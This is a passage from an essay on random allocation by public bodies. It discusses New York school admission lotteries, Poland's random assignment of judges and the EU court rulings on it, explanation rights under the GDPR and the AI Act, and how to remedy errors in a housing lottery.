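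The high school survey drew 136 answers in 2021, 253 in 2022 and 647 by May 2023, from more than 70,000 applicants a year. It covered about a quarter of the schools. Only 7 to 9 percent of respondents were from low-income families, compared with about 72 percent of applicants. The results therefore have large gaps, particularly at schools that poorer families choose, but these gaps do not make a cut-off wrong if parents reported their numbers correctly.

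The answers still showed, for example, that some children had written application essays for nothing. Beacon High School, one of the most popular schools, asked applicants for essays but admitted only those with a perfect assessment score and a lottery number beginning with 6 or lower.

The department also broke its promise to draw a new random number for each waiting list. Parents who compared their children's positions suspected that it had reused numbers. A child has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the worst tenth of four waiting lists if each list uses a new number, but about a 1 in 10 chance if they all use the same one. In July 2022 the department confirmed that it had not redrawn the numbers for some schools. Children with good numbers had received several further offers, while some unmatched children had no hope of one.

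Marian thinks the fairest rule for waiting lists is to reverse the original numbers, and that a redraw is a reasonable alternative. But if families knew about the reversal when they ranked schools, a child with a terrible number could rank the most popular schools in order to be first on those schools' waiting lists. A redraw creates a weaker version of the same incentive.

The department refused to release the cut-offs themselves, saying that no compilation of them existed and that making one would require extensive programming. Marian objects that anyone verifying the match should routinely produce the cut-offs. Her survey continued, and *2025 NYC HS Admission Lottery Results* was still collecting answers to identify them.

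Releasing the numbers before families apply also prevents the department from later changing a child's number without the family noticing. But early release does not prove that the number was random. To prove that, the department would have to disclose how it generated all the numbers and from what seed.

### Random judges in Poland

In August 2017 a reform in Poland introduced the random assignment of judges, and campaigners spent years seeking the algorithm behind it. The Ministry of Justice controlled the software and refused to publish its source code. On 11 December 2018 an administrative court in Warsaw upheld the refusal. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska, which had requested the code, reports the court's reasons in *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*. The court called the code a technical tool that contained no message about public matters. It added that copyright protected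 the code, that disclosure might help outsiders interfere with draws, and that checking such tools was a job for specialised bodies.

The last reason is the strongest. A confidential inspection can be as good as a public one if a competent person does it and reports the result. The fear of interference is less persuasive, because a sound draw does not depend on secret code.

Another group, the foundation Moje Państwo, had more success. Digital Freedom Fund's *Access to government algorithms in Poland* reports that in 2021 Poland's highest administrative court ordered the minister to provide details of the algorithm and called it public information. DELab UW's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* is more cautious, because the judgment left the limits of the right to such information unclear.

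The ministry then published 46 pages describing the algorithm. An engineer consulted by Moje Państwo replied that the public could not fully trust the system unless the source of randomness was open too, along with inputs such as the list of judges and their shares of cases. A litigant who has only a description of the algorithm cannot recompute the assignment of her own case.

A later dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, an internal body of a Warsaw court had released a judge from her cases, and the software then picked a replacement. The court hearing the case asked whether a judge chosen by secret code under a minister's control could be a lawful tribunal. Someone who wants to remove a particular judge does not need to control who replaces her, and EU Law Radar points out that a draw can make an improper removal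 look like chance.

On 19 March 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Spielmann, proposed an answer that focused on the removal of cases from a judge. In his view, the law must state the criteria for removal and require reasons. He considered random assignment acceptable if it has safeguards against arbitrary use and interference. He also concluded that the judge does not need a separate right of appeal if the parties or the court can have the assignment reviewed within the case.

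The court gave its judgment on 15 October 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that it accepted the newly assigned court as independent and lawfully established, even though the judge had no way to challenge the reassignment. The ruling concerned a judge released at her own request, so it offers less support to an authority that removes a judge against her will. The court also said that the system should follow transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. However, the rules can be transparent without disclosing the seed and the log, and without these a litigant may be unable to tell whether the system followed the rules in her case.

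By then people in Poland were also arguing about how much to leave to chance. A regulation of 29 September 2025 departed from random assignment in some cases. Brussels Signal's *In Tusk's Poland, justice isn't blind* (2025), an opinion piece hostile to the government, complains that court managers could now appoint two judges themselves. On 12 November Poland's Constitutional Tribunal unanimously held that parts of the regulation were unlawful. Within two months the EU court had ruled that the tribunal was no longer independent and impartial, as Jaraczewski and Pech (2026) discuss in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*. The authority of the tribunal's judgment against the regulation is therefore in doubt.

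### Giving reasons when the reason is chance

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some rights when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It also requires safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that the organisation must clearly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that giving only a formula is not enough.

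An authority can't give a reason why a particular applicant lost a random draw, but it could tell her that she was one of 413 people competing for 30 places in group B, which gave her a 7.3 percent chance, and that the seed put her 57th. It should also explain why she was in group B and how to recompute the result. In a weighted lottery, the reasons for her weight matter most, because those are what she may be able to dispute.

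A human reviewer should be able to correct errors, such as a lost application or an applicant placed in the wrong group, but should not give someone a place because he argued well.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect a person and are based on certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in education, employment and public benefits. The person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. EU Law Radar notes that a random number generator is not obviously an AI system. The right therefore matters mostly when a model has scored applicants, or set their odds, before the draw. An applicant could then learn that a model had put her in the group with low odds.

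Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems in fields such as education and employment, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on Article 86 should check the amended text for the current dates.

### Comparing the remedies

Suppose 300 people apply for 20 flats, and a software error leaves 30 applicants off the list. The town draws 20 winners from the other 270. Each of the 30 should have had a 1 in 15 chance, or 6.7 percent, but had none. Each of the others had a slightly higher chance than that, 7.4 percent.

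| Remedy | Flats needed | Chance for each omitted person | Winners who lose their flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the draw with all 300 | 20 | 6.7% | About 19 |
| Give every omitted person a flat | 50 | 100% | None |
| Draw two extra flats among the 30 | 22 | 6.7% | None |
| Insert the 30 into the original order | 20 | 6.7% | About 2 |
| Let the result stand | 20 | 0 | None |

A rerun restores everyone's proper odds, but it takes flats from about 19 people who did nothing wrong to give about two flats to the people the town omitted. A rerun is fair if the winners have not yet relied on the result, or if there was no valid draw to protect, as with the 2012 diversity visa lottery. It is also appropriate if an insider chose the seed and nobody can tell whom he meant to help.

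Dismissing a jury panel is also a kind of rerun. Before a trial it does little harm, because nobody has a claim to sit on a jury. After a verdict, a rerun may require a second trial, when witnesses remember less and some are no longer available.

Adding a place is the best remedy for someone who can prove that she would have won. A school that computed its list wrongly can often take a 31st pupil. The town should not give flats to all 30 omitted applicants, even if it has enough, because each of them lost only a 1 in 15 chance of getting one.

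The compensating draw offers two extra flats to the 30 people, which restores their 1 in 15 chance and lets the original winners keep their homes. If the town takes those flats from next year's 20, and another 300 people apply, each new applicant's chance falls from 6.7 to 6 percent. That is a small reduction for each of them, but they had no part in the error either, so the town should try to find new flats first.

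If the town sorted applicants by keyed hash, it doesn't need a second draw. It can compute the hashes of the 30 omitted people with the original seed and check which of them would have been in the top 20. On average there would be two, although about one time in nine there would be none. The town gives flats to those people and, if it has no spare ones, takes them from the lowest-ranked winners. This works only if each person's label, such as an application number, was fixed before the seed was known, because otherwise an official could choose a label that wins.

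Letting the result stand is fair if the error could not have hurt anyone. For example, if ten dead people were on the list and none of them won, the same 20 living people would have won without the extra names. Letting the result stand may also be the least bad choice when tenants have lived in the flats for years. The town could compensate people for the chance they lost.

English law has compensated people for lost chances for more than a century. In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), a theatre manager failed to give a contestant a reasonable opportunity to attend her interview. She was one of 50 finalists for 12 engagements, and the court upheld an award of £100 although nobody could know whether she would have won. If a flat were worth £30,000 to a tenant, a 1 in 15 chance of getting it would be worth £2,000 on average. Paying that amount to all 30 people would cost £60,000, the value of two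 flats.

### Notice, deadlines and records

The town should announce before the draw which remedy it will use for each kind of error. If officials decide afterwards, they can see who gains from a rerun or from letting the result stand. The notice should also name the source of a replacement seed and the person who will hear objections. That person should not work for the housing office.

Winners need to know that their places are provisional. The town could publish the result four weeks before it hands over the keys, allowing two weeks for objections and two to decide them. If the benefit expires, as a diversity visa winner's eligibility does on 30 September, the process has to finish well before the expiry date.

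A short deadline is reasonable for errors that applicants can find by recomputing the draw, but unfair for hidden ones. Garcia-Dorantes could hardly have objected at trial to a programming error that became public ten months later. The time limit for such errors should run from discovery, perhaps with a final limit of a few years. The town could restrict late claims to a compensating draw or money, so that tenants don't have to fear losing their homes.

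The town must keep its records for at least as long as applicants can object. Federal courts must keep jury selection records for four years after they replace the list, and the town could do the same with its frozen list, deletions, program, seed and log of runs. It should also send every applicant her label, group, odds and position with the result, so that she can find out what to challenge without a campaign like the one in New York.
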